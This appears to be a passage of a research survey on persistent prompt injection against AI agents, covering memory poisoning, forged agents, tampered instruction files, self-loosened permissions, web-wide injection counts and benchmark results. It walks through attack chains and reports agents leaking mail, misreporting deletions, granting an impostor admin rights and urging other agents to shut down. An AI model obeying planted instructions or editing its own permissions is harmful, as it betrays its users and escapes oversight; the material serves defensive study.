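OpenAI had tried to keep memory and outside services apart. Once a chat had used a connector, ChatGPT's link to a service such as Gmail, it could not use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web addresses from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector. The rule saved in memory contained no web address, only a reference to an email. The attacker could therefore update the instructions by sending a new email, though the user could interrupt the attack by deleting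 the email.

A scheduled task or a new agent can leak data later. A scheduled task runs without the user starting it. PromptArmor notes that the weekly review in its Copilot Cowork attack is the sort of task people automate. If a user scheduled it, the poisoned skill could leak new files every week without the attacker having to create a schedule.

In *AgentForger Part 1* (2026), by the security research group Zenity Labs, the attacker did create one, along with a new agent to carry it out. OpenAI's Workspace Agents let a company's employees build agents by describing them in ordinary language. Zenity Labs found that the page for building agents accepted a description inside a web link and submitted it automatically. A logged-in employee who clicked such a link would start building the agent it described without typing anything.

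Using the text in the link, the builder created an agent and gave it the mail, chat and calendar connections that the employee had already authorised, without a new request for consent. The builder also changed the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask", published the agent and set up several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes. A preview ran the new agent immediately on the employee's real accounts, though users might expect a preview to be a harmless test.

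The attacker's text arrived through a link that a person clicked, not in content that an agent read during a task. Zenity Labs therefore classes the flaw as a form of cross-site request forgery, a web attack in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The builder received the text as if the employee had typed it, so a defence that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would not have applied. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. This blocks the attack, but it would not by itself delete an agent already built.

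### What removes a standing order

Suppose the administrator finds the stranger's email and starts to clean up. In the table below, resetting the assistant means clearing its memory, schedules and settings and restoring its original instructions. Revoking access means removing its permission to use the mailbox. The entries follow from where each order is stored, and products differ in what their reset buttons cover.

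| Where the order lives | Delete the email | End the session | Reset the assistant | Revoke its access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the mail server | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Rule in the assistant's memory | Survives, unless it refers back to the email | Survives | Removed | Remains stored but can't reach the mail |
| Scheduled task of the assistant | Survives, unless it refers back to the email | Survives | Removed, if the reset covers schedules | Still runs but can't reach the mail |
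| Separate new agent | Survives, unless it refers back to the email | Survives | Survives | Survives if the new agent has its own access |

Deleting the email removes only the original injection, and ending the session has no effect on any of the orders. Revoking the assistant's access leaves the mail-server rule working, because the mail service no longer needs the assistant. If the rule is in the assistant's memory, revoking access stops the forwarding, but the assistant may start again if the administrator restores access without clearing the memory.

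The administrator may not know that a separate agent exists. The forged agent in Zenity Labs' demonstration used connections that the employee had made for ChatGPT generally, so disconnecting ChatGPT from the mailbox should have stopped the agent from reading mail, but resetting a different assistant would not have. To be thorough, the administrator would have to check the mailbox's forwarding rules, the assistant's memory, its schedules and the list of agents on the account. None of these steps recovers mail that has already been leaked, and any password or login code in that mail needs replacing.

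A standing order can also be much broader than "forward my mail". In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the forged agent checked the employee's inbox at each run for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The employee took no action after the first click. In response to successive orders, the agent mapped the organisation's people and projects, searched shared files and found a confidential term sheet for an acquisition. It also collected a password from Slack and sent colleagues a Teams message that led to a fake login page.

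The rule that ZombieAgent saved in memory worked similarly, directing ChatGPT to follow whatever instructions the attacker's email contained. With such a rule in place, an attacker doesn't have to choose a goal in advance. If the administrator later blocks one kind of action, the attacker can request another in the next email.

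## How can an agent be made to change its own instructions, memory or permissions?

The stranger also ordered the office assistant to rewrite its own system prompt. This is possible here because the prompt is an ordinary file, but products differ a good deal in where they keep their instructions. An attacker may not need to change the prompt at all, because adding a line to the agent's memory or changing a permission can have much the same effect.

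### Where the instructions are

In a hosted chat product, the system prompt is usually stored on the developer's server, which adds it to each request. The model reads the prompt but has no tool for changing the stored copy. An injection may get the model to ignore the prompt for a while, but the next conversation starts from the original text.

Agents that run on a user's own computer often build much of their prompt from text files in a working folder. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known ones: CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and SOUL.md for OpenClaw. The software loads these files when a session starts, and the agent can update them.

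*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes separate OpenClaw files for the agent's persona, its operating instructions, its notes on tools and a profile of the user. OpenClaw puts all of these files into the model's context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. Another file holds a checklist that the agent goes through every 30 minutes by default, so a line added there works like a scheduled task.

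Developers let an agent write to its own memory because keeping notes makes it better at its job. In Gadgil and colleagues' test workspace, a file of general rules instructed the agent to record anything that might be useful later, without asking the user first.

Memory is often a separate store of short notes about the user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems where the model saves notes by calling a memory tool, as in ChatGPT and similar products, from those where a separate program follows the conversation and selects what to save. When a new session begins, the software may load every note or only those relevant to the user's request.

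| Where the instruction is | When it takes effect | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the developer's server | On every request | Usually not |
| Instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, SOUL.md) | At the start of a session, or on every turn | Yes, if its file tool can write there |
| Notes that an instruction file refers to | When the agent opens them | Yes, if its file tool can write there |
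| Memory | When the software loads it | Yes, through a memory tool or a program that summarises conversations |
| Skills | When a task calls for them | Yes, if its file tool can write there |
| Settings and permissions | When the surrounding software reads them | Only if the settings file is writable |

Text planted in an agent's instructions or memory has an effect only if the model follows it, but a changed setting takes effect regardless, because ordinary software acts on it.

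In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare OpenClaw and similar agents with an ordinary computer. An operating system can control who may write to a file and check whether it has been tampered with. They argue that these agents generally lack both protections for their memory and configuration files, even though the software loads those files at every start and treats them as authoritative.

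In the office, the assistant could carry out the stranger's order with a single tool call. It wouldn't have to replace the whole prompt. It could add just one sentence, which the user would be less likely to notice.

### Write, reload, act

The example from Chang and colleagues of an invoice that plants a rule about all later invoices shows how a stored rule does its work. The attack begins when a user asks for a summary of the invoice, and it takes three steps:

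1. **Write.** While working on the summary, the agent calls its memory tool and saves the rule. The user still gets a correct summary.
2. **Reload.** Some weeks later, the user asks the agent to deal with an invoice from another supplier. The software loads the agent's memory, including the rule, into the new context. The first invoice isn't in that context, and the user may have deleted it by then.
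3. **Act.** The agent follows the rule and sends the second invoice to the attacker.

The attacker's sentence gains authority between the first step and the last. In the notation of He and colleagues, it first reaches the model as part of $o$, the results of tool calls, which should carry no authority. After the reload, it returns alongside $s$, the system prompt, as guidance that the user supposedly wanted. Microsoft (2026) similarly writes, in a February post on what it calls AI memory poisoning, that the assistant treats the injected instructions as the user's own preferences.

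Training models to better identify where text comes from would not fully solve this. Even a model that never mistook injected text for a user's message could follow the stored rule, because the rule does come from memory. Unless the software recorded where each note came from, nothing in the new context would show that the rule came from a supplier's invoice.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare such attacks with stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. There, an attacker submits a comment that contains program code, the site saves it, and the browser of each later visitor runs it. In both cases the attacker can be long gone when the harm occurs. Xie and colleagues divide the attack on agents into injection, persistence, incorporation (the stored text enters a later context) and activation (it changes what the agent does). The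 chance of success is then a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{load} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{load}).$$

The researchers tested five models on 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, using an agent that resembled OpenClaw. After the first session, they discarded the conversation, kept only the stored state and started again with a harmless request. On average, the agents wrote the attacker's content to stored state in 77.4% of cases, loaded it in 86.3% of the cases where they had written it, and acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where they had loaded it. Multiplying these averages gives about 43%, close to the 41.9% the researchers measured for all three steps together.

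The models failed at different points. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 wrote the content only 37% of the time, but acted on it every time it was loaded. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, wrote it 96% of the time but then acted on it in only 40% of cases. Their overall rates were fairly close, at 35% and 28%. GLM-5.1 would therefore have looked far safer than Llama-3.1-8B if only the write had been measured, and far worse if only the last step had been.

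Each of these tests opened with the adversarial request itself. An order buried in a long email might lead to fewer writes.

### A role adopted for one conversation

An agent's behaviour can change without self-modification. Suppose an email gets the office assistant to answer like an eager salesman. The assistant may keep this up for an hour, because the email and its own earlier answers are still in the context. When the user starts a new conversation, the behaviour stops, and the assistant's files, memory and settings are unchanged.

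A tester can tell a temporary role from a lasting change by starting a new session without the original text and checking whether the behaviour returns.

A delayed attack doesn't change the agent's state if it all happens in one conversation. Chang and colleagues give a version of the invoice text that applies only if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent might summarise the invoice and answer several other questions, then leak the invoice only when the user asks it to pay.

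However, a temporary role could become a lasting one even if the attacker never asked the agent to remember it. Before OpenClaw compresses a conversation that has grown too long, it prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files. Programs that summarise conversations for later use do something similar. Either process could store an injected role as a fact about how the user likes to work.

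Deleting information from an agent's files does not remove it from a session that is already running. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed an agent to erase people's names from its memory. The agent removed them from its files and reported that the record was gone, but the conversation containing the names was still in its context.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Johann Rehberger, who runs the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the whole sequence on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant with access to a company's mail, chats and documents. Microsoft gave Copilot a long-term memory in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how an attacker could use a shared document and that memory to steal secrets from later conversations.

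The document looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. The hidden text made the next step depend on the user's reply, and after either a yes or a no, Copilot saved an instruction to its memory. The only sign was a small "Memory updated" line under the user's message.

From then on, whenever the user put a password or a code into a conversation, Copilot produced a page preview that loaded a file from the attacker's server, whose web address contained the secret. This would have continued until somebody removed the entry from memory. An injection could also delete genuine memories by the same route, which an attacker could use to hide evidence of the attack.

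The question about Einstein was meant to get a reply from the user before the memory write, so that the write would look less like something the document had caused. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation and reports that it often gets past a product's safeguards. Users also got the summary they had asked for, so they had little reason to check their settings.

The attack needed a lasting write to memory and a way to send data out, but no shell or file-writing tool. Rehberger reported the problems in October and November 2025. Microsoft reported the memory flaw as fixed in December 2025 and closed the preview route for sending data out in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix is probably more model training and more filtering of incoming content, which would make such writes less common but still possible.

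Copilot's memory was on by default, and companies would have had trouble investigating such an attack. As late as April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that memory changes left no entry in the audit log. In a June post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot now records memory updates in that log and checks explicit memory writes against what the user intended. The post credits Rehberger and two other researchers. Microsoft also explains that memory helps attackers because they no longer have to achieve everything in a single prompt. They can plant something and wait until the original context has gone and the user is less alert.

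### When the hostile rule is already in the file

Gadgil and colleagues studied the second half of the process, the reload and the action. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on personal finance and a small programming project. Then they planted one of three rules in the file where a user might expect to find such a rule.

- **Credential theft.** A rule in the automatically loaded instruction file required every new program file to contain code that reads the user's private login key and prints it. The rule presented this as part of a licence audit.
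- **A vulnerable package.** A note on preferred tools directed the agent to install an old version of a software library with known security flaws.
- **Brand promotion.** A file of general behaviour rules directed the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The user made ordinary requests, such as adding a search algorithm to the project or improving how they managed everyday spending. In one series of tests, the agent did one such task, then an unrelated task in a second session, and then a task like the first in a third session. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule in the first and third sessions, and how often the rule was still in the files at the end. Each figure comes from ten trials.

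| Model | Credential theft: first → third session (rule remains) | Vulnerable package: first → third session (rule remains) | Brand promotion: first → third session (rule remains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100% (100%) | 80% → 10% (100%) | 10% → 0% (60%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% (100%) | 70% → 90% (100%) | 0% → 0% (90%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0% (0%) | 0% → 0% (100%) | 40% → 20% (50%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% (20%) | 80% → 10% (100%) | 100% → 90% (100%) |

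Opus 4.7 never wrote the key-reading code, but the rule remained in place after every run. It behaved similarly with the credit card. It flagged the rule as a probable injection, ignored it, and offered to delete the lines if the user agreed. Such caution about editing someone else's files is reasonable, but it leaves the rule there for the next session, and a user running out of quota may switch to a cheaper model. Gadgil and colleagues therefore count success and persistence separately.

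Some of the other agents repaired the files themselves, using the same write access that makes an agent vulnerable. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 sometimes deleted the credit-card rule, and both GPT models usually replaced the credential rule with a security rule of their own.

The agent can also make the attack worse. In one case, GPT-5.2 moved the attacker's instruction from the notes into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, where every later session would load it automatically. GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable package, but the researchers attributed this to a failure to carry out the instruction, since the model did not treat it as malicious.

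Haiku's rate rose from 60% to 100% because it had put the key-reading code into a program file in the first session. When it later wrote a similar program, the existing file made the code look normal. By then, deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md would not have been enough to stop it. The rate for the package fell from 80% to 10% because the package was already installed and the agents saw no need to install it again, so the fall does not show resistance.

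These numbers have limits. Each rule sat in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest in general. Ten trials is also very few. If an agent never misbehaves in ten independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Haiku's own rate of credential theft in a first session varied between 60% and 80% from one series to another.

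All three rules get into the agent's state in the same way, but blocking shell commands would stop only the package rule from working, because it needs a command. The key-reading code needs only a file-writing tool, though it does nothing until somebody runs the program. The credit-card advice needs only the agent's answer.

### Getting the rule in

Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules themselves, which affects how worrying the results are. In early trials, they found it difficult to make the agents overwrite their instruction files through outside text, even though a workspace rule encouraged the agents to write down nearly anything useful. The stranger's order to rewrite the system prompt may therefore fail quite often, even when the assistant has every permission it needs.

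An attacker can also get a rule into these files by sharing an instruction file or skill in a public repository, since a user who copies one adopts everything in it. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Snyk on a real campaign of this kind, in which malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skills site, poisoned SOUL.md and memory files to persist. According to Niu and colleagues, researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub.

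The agent's memory may also be an easier target than its instruction files. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether an ordinary-looking document could get an assistant to store a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The memory would have no effect until a later conversation made it relevant. They made 700 test cases by pairing documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with target memories. The memory concerned the assistant's views or manner in 500 cases and its actions with tools in the other 200.

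The search for an effective wording used one language model to propose texts and another to criticise the failures, over many rounds. It produced a template that could be reused with any document and any false memory. The tests then covered six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table below gives the ranges across the models for memories about actions. Its first row is for models that write to memory with their own tool.

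| Stage | Later request related to the memory | Later request unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the memory | 6.5% to 97% | 6.5% to 97% |
| The software retrieves it | 94% to 98% | 13% to 18% |
| The agent acts on it, once retrieved | 60% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| All stages together | 3% to 66% | 0% to 5% |

The rates of 60% to 89% highlighted in the paper's summary measure only the last step, in which the model acts on a malicious memory it has already stored and retrieved. Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the memories it retrieved for related requests, but it had stored only 6.5% of the attacker's memories, so the attack's overall success rate was about 4%. Storing the memory was the hard part of attacking this model, but it was hardly an obstacle with GPT-5.4, which stored 97%.

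Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to store memories that concerned only its conversation, and stored 64% of them. Models were generally more likely to store a preference than an instruction to act, and memories about leaking data were among the harder ones to plant.

The attacker's effort made a large difference. The optimised template got GPT-5.4 to store 97% of the memories about actions, compared with 3% for an older attack that hides the false memory in a fabricated customer review. Gadgil and colleagues failed to get rules into instruction files, but their exploration was preliminary and they did not run a search of this kind. Their result suggests, as they suspect, that agents treat such files as more privileged than ordinary notes, but it is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare.

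The software around the model also affects how much it stores. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's product, and clearly less in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory differently.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, the results confirm that the problem exists in live products but cannot be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed. The figures also cover only whether the products stored the memory, not whether they later used it.

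### A finished task with one detail changed

A user may not notice that an agent is following a stored rule that serves someone else. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how visible the effects of a stored rule are. In one example, an imported note directs the agent to name the company Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. The user removes the note, then in a new session asks for a summary of an expense report. The report's records name Northstar Travel as the recipient, but the agent delivers a complete, tidy summary that names Harbor Clearing.

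Researchers built 288 such cases and ran them on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had retained the rule from outside content, its later decision followed the attacker's choice in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination of agent and model. On average, 56% of cases also had a formally complete result and no odd behaviour, such as loops or contradictions. GPT-5 served as the judge.

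These rates count only the cases in which the agent retained the rule. The test also made retention fairly likely, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the agent got a second chance if it hadn't saved one. The figures show what a rule can do once it is stored, but they don't measure how often a stranger's email would cause an agent to store one.

The rules weakened only slowly when agents did other work before the later task. In a separate test with Claude Code, the researchers inserted four unrelated sessions between the injection and that task. Among agents that had retained the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

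The rule also worked when the researchers put it into a picture on a seller's web page. Claude Code with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 later favoured that seller's poor offer in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% when the picture was clean. A few of the agents given the altered picture followed the rule even though the check had found no complete version of it in their memory, so inspecting stored notes may miss some of the influence.

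### A link in place of a rule

The memory entry doesn't have to contain the attacker's orders. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and a shared chat server. Contrary to OpenClaw's recommendations, the agents also had unrestricted shell access and took messages from people other than their owners. The researchers looked for things that could go wrong and did not estimate how often they would.

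One researcher, who did not own the agent, suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for the chat server. The agent agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document stayed on a public website, where the researcher could keep editing it.

The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own prescribed behaviour, and later a list of banned members. At first the agent refused to follow the holiday rules about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied in every case. The agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

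The agent's state changed only once, when it saved the link. After that, comparing its memory file from one day to the next would have shown no difference, even if the instructions at the link had changed completely. The rule that ZombieAgent planted in ChatGPT's memory similarly pointed to an email.

In another case, described by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher impersonated the agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. In the existing channel, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange and accepted the name as proof. It then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. The attacker spoke to the agent directly instead of hiding an instruction in an email, but the case shows how much of itself an agent can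 rewrite in one conversation if nothing outside the model protects the files.

### Permissions

A changed permission can undo a block on shell commands. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, and a settings file determines when they ask. In 2025, Rehberger found that an injection could get GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to edit its own settings so that it no longer needed the user's approval for later actions. The injected goal was only a file edit, but the edit let Copilot run commands without approval.

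Microsoft fixed the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions of the Visual Studio programming environment as 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12.

If the administrator's list of permitted tools is in a file that the office assistant can write to, a single similar edit might restore the assistant's shell by the next time the software starts. The same injection can't restore the shell if the list is on a server that the assistant can't reach or in a file that the operating system protects from it.

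An agent that cannot change its own settings may still have them changed by another agent. Willison's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025) reports that by September 2025, sensible coding agents could no longer change their own settings. Rehberger then showed that two agents on the same computer, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, could change each other's. An injection makes the first agent loosen the second's permissions, and the second can then loosen the first's. An administrator who locks the office assistant's settings would therefore also have to stop every other agent on the machine from changing them.

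## Do attackers change goals, and which injected goals succeed?

After the administrator removes the shell, the office assistant can still leak mail and change its own instructions. How much this matters depends partly on what attackers want. Researchers have direct evidence that attackers as a group pursue different goals, but only indirect evidence that an attacker who can't get a command run will try for something else.

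If one attacker wants a shell and another wants the company's email, blocking shell commands does nothing to protect the email, so the administrator has reason to worry even if neither attacker changes goals. How much the block protects against the first attacker depends on whether that attacker switches to another goal.

### What injections on real web pages ask for

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two services that scan for internet-connected machines. It confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website). The table lists the most common purposes and those most relevant to an agent with tools. One injection can count under several purposes.

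| What the text asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense output, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| No reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| A response that shows the reader is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Praise, promotion or citation | 1,521 | 139 |
| "Model self-modification" | 263 | 28 |
| A command | 157 | 24 |
| Secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

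Most of these texts are unlike the stranger's email. Site operators supplied 78% of them, often to confuse or turn away programs that copy their pages. Even the 157 requests to run commands look more like sabotage than attempts to take over a computer, since the published examples would delete a database or a computer's files.

The researchers list 263 cases of "model self-modification" as a form of disruption aimed at customer-support agents, but they don't define the label or give an example in their discussion of objectives. The label may cover instructions to behave differently for the rest of a conversation, which would leave the agent's stored state unchanged. The figure therefore can't be used as a count of attempts to rewrite an agent's memory or files.

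Counting individual injections also exaggerates some differences, because an operator can put the same text on every page of a site. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Requests for commands outnumber requests for secrets by twelve to one when counted by injection, but by 24 to 10 when counted by host.

The search method probably biases the counts further. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, then checked the 31,206 matches in context and found that about half were real injections. Checking removes false matches, but it can't recover injections that contain none of the phrases. Of the injections found, 99% tried to replace the model's task outright, which is unsurprising because so many of the search phrases do that.

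This bias probably doesn't affect all goals equally. Thieves have a reason to avoid stock phrases, because filters look for the same ones, but site owners who want to annoy scrapers do not. The list included phrases for extracting secrets, but a polite request to send a copy of a document to some address might not match any of them. The search also did not cover private mail, where the most valuable data is, or text inside images. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound. The 13 requests for secrets are therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely want data.

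The security firm Forcepoint found ten injections on the web, a much smaller collection with more obviously criminal goals. Some of them appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One instructs an agent to delete files, another is meant to obtain a secret key, and a third contains full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others tell the model not to answer questions about a page, or to credit a named consultant and recommend hiring him. Forcepoint's examples also tend to open with stock phrases, so they may share the same bias. Ten examples are too few to show how common each goal is, but people are already writing injections to commit theft and fraud as well as to run commands.

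### Which goals succeed

The injected texts in the large survey rarely worked on models that were only summarising a page. The researchers tested 100 of the texts on 13 models, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. These runs involved no tools, so we can't tell from them whether an agent would leak a file or run a command.

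*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an early comparison of attacker goals for agents with tools. CAISI used AgentDojo to test agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. It added three kinds of attacker goal: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents frequently obeyed all three kinds of instruction.

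CAISI then compared five tasks. Four were fairly short: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, sending out a login code, and sending the phishing emails. The fifth was much longer and required the agent to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand.

On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. The malicious script had a high success rate and the ransom task a low one. The ransom task has many steps, and the agent could fail at any of them, while stealing a single file takes far fewer. The difference in success rates therefore may not mean that it is easier to make an agent run commands than to make it leak data.

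When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance of success even with repeated attempts, and a single average for all goals doesn't show this.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a far larger set of attacks from a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios fixed the user's task, where the injected text would go and the harmful action. Many of the actions needed no shell. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read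 and leave it out of its summary. In another, the attacker had to make the agent post a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars.

The results by type of agent are as follows, as shares of all attempts:

- 4.82% for agents that use tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and home automation
- 3.13% for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard
- 2.51% for coding agents

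These rates aren't broken down by goal. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts but relied more on simulation for the others, which they suggest may explain the lower rate for coding.

An attacker who would accept any of several goals needs only one that works, so the average success rate across goals understates what that attacker can achieve. The number of scenarios that participants broke at least once is more useful here. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke 13 of its 37 scored scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants broke all 37.

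Participants had advantages over the office's stranger, because they saw the conversation in advance and knew the exact action they had to cause. But an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's answer hid what it had done, so agents carried out harmful actions more often than the success rates suggest. This matters for theft, because the attacker has the forwarded mail even if the agent then tells the user about it.

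*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five attacker goals on OpenClaw, using a real server with test accounts for mail and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The goals were to email wallet files to an outsider, turn off the server's firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, email out a summary of recent messages, and transfer cryptocurrency. For email, local documents and a public tutorial page, it combined every goal with the same ten wordings. The success rate across all 169 test cases ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

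Zhao and colleagues give these rates by channel, not by goal. In group chats, however, all five goals succeeded on all three chat services with all five models, so it made no difference whether the attacker wanted data, money, a command run or a weaker firewall. The researchers traced this partly to OpenClaw's software, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the same label as the user's own.

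Whether an attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded depended far more on its route than on its goal. The model followed only one of 50 email attacks with the same five goals, while 15 of its 18 failures in the whole test came through group chats.

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported success by type of harmful action. They built 120 test cases around invented workplaces, including a clinic and a law office, and delivered each attack in a skill file, an email or a web page. They ran every case three times and took the majority result. The table shows the share of cases in which an OpenClaw agent fully carried out the harmful action.

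| Harmful action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Putting private data into a report, draft or similar document | 65% | Up to 93% (GPT-5.1) |
| Overwriting company files, or accepting a false recipient or payee | 30% to 35% | 55% to 70% |
| Sending credentials to an outsider, or deleting files | 0% | 60% to 63% (GPT-5.1) |

Wei and colleagues call the first row data exfiltration, but a secret in a draft hasn't yet reached an outsider, and the user may still notice it. This helps explain why Sonnet 4.6 disclosed private data in 65% of cases but never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address. The two zeros also come from only about 15 cases each. Zero successes in 15 independent cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

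The agent ran a planted script that overwrote the company's files, not the agent's own state. Blocking shell commands would probably have stopped that attack, but it would not have stopped the ones involving the false payee or the secrets in a draft.

Email attacks succeeded in 45% of cases with Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with GPT-5.1, but only because the messages seemed to come from colleagues. The agents rejected requests from unknown addresses however they were framed, so the stranger's email to the office assistant would probably have been much less likely to succeed.

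These studies don't support a general ranking of goals. CAISI found that running a script was easy and a long theft was hard, while Wei and colleagues found disclosure easiest and deletion among the hardest for Sonnet 4.6. Differences in the number of steps, the wording and the model could account for much of this variation. The administrator therefore has no good reason to assume that the goals left after the block are harder to achieve than the one it removed.

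None of the rates covers a lasting change to an agent's own memory or instructions. The memory experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Pulipaka and colleagues are a better guide to that goal, as is *Bad Memory*, in which Gadgil and colleagues had trouble getting agents to overwrite instruction files.

### Whether a blocked attacker asks for something else

Researchers could test directly whether attackers change goals by limiting injections to a single route, blocking shell commands, and recording what the attackers ask for next. CAISI, Dziemian and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues did not run such a test. The survey of web pages could not have tested this, because it counts texts without following the people who wrote them.

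Many of those people may not adapt. The injections in the survey are mostly fixed sentences that someone put on a page and left there. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. If the injection is an instruction to run a shell command and the agent has no shell, the attack fails.

Researchers who attack agents usually adapt by changing their methods while keeping the same goal. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* also adapts its attacks by revising their wording. With ZombieAgent, Radware found a new way to leak data after OpenAI closed the old one. When coding agents could no longer loosen their own permissions, Rehberger had two agents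 loosen each other's.

This pattern may reflect how researchers work more than how criminals behave. Researchers fix a goal in advance so they have something to measure, but a criminal who wants money has no such reason to keep trying for a shell if stolen email would also make money.

Wei and colleagues come closest to showing an attacker changing goals after a refusal. They went through five generations of email attacks, and the first four failed. The earliest emails asked for secrets. Later ones were meant to get the agent to accept a false value in its work, and the last generation succeeded with a fraudulent bank routing number. In general, the agents refused unusual new actions, such as forwarding a file of passwords, more readily than changes to work already under way. If that pattern holds, an assistant should be more likely to refuse an order to forward all future mail than a small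 change to a message it is already writing.

The sequence is suggestive, but Wei and colleagues changed the wording and supporting material along with the goal, so it is unclear which change made the difference. They were also building a benchmark, so any harmful outcome served their purpose, whereas an attacker who needs a particular password gains nothing from a false routing number.

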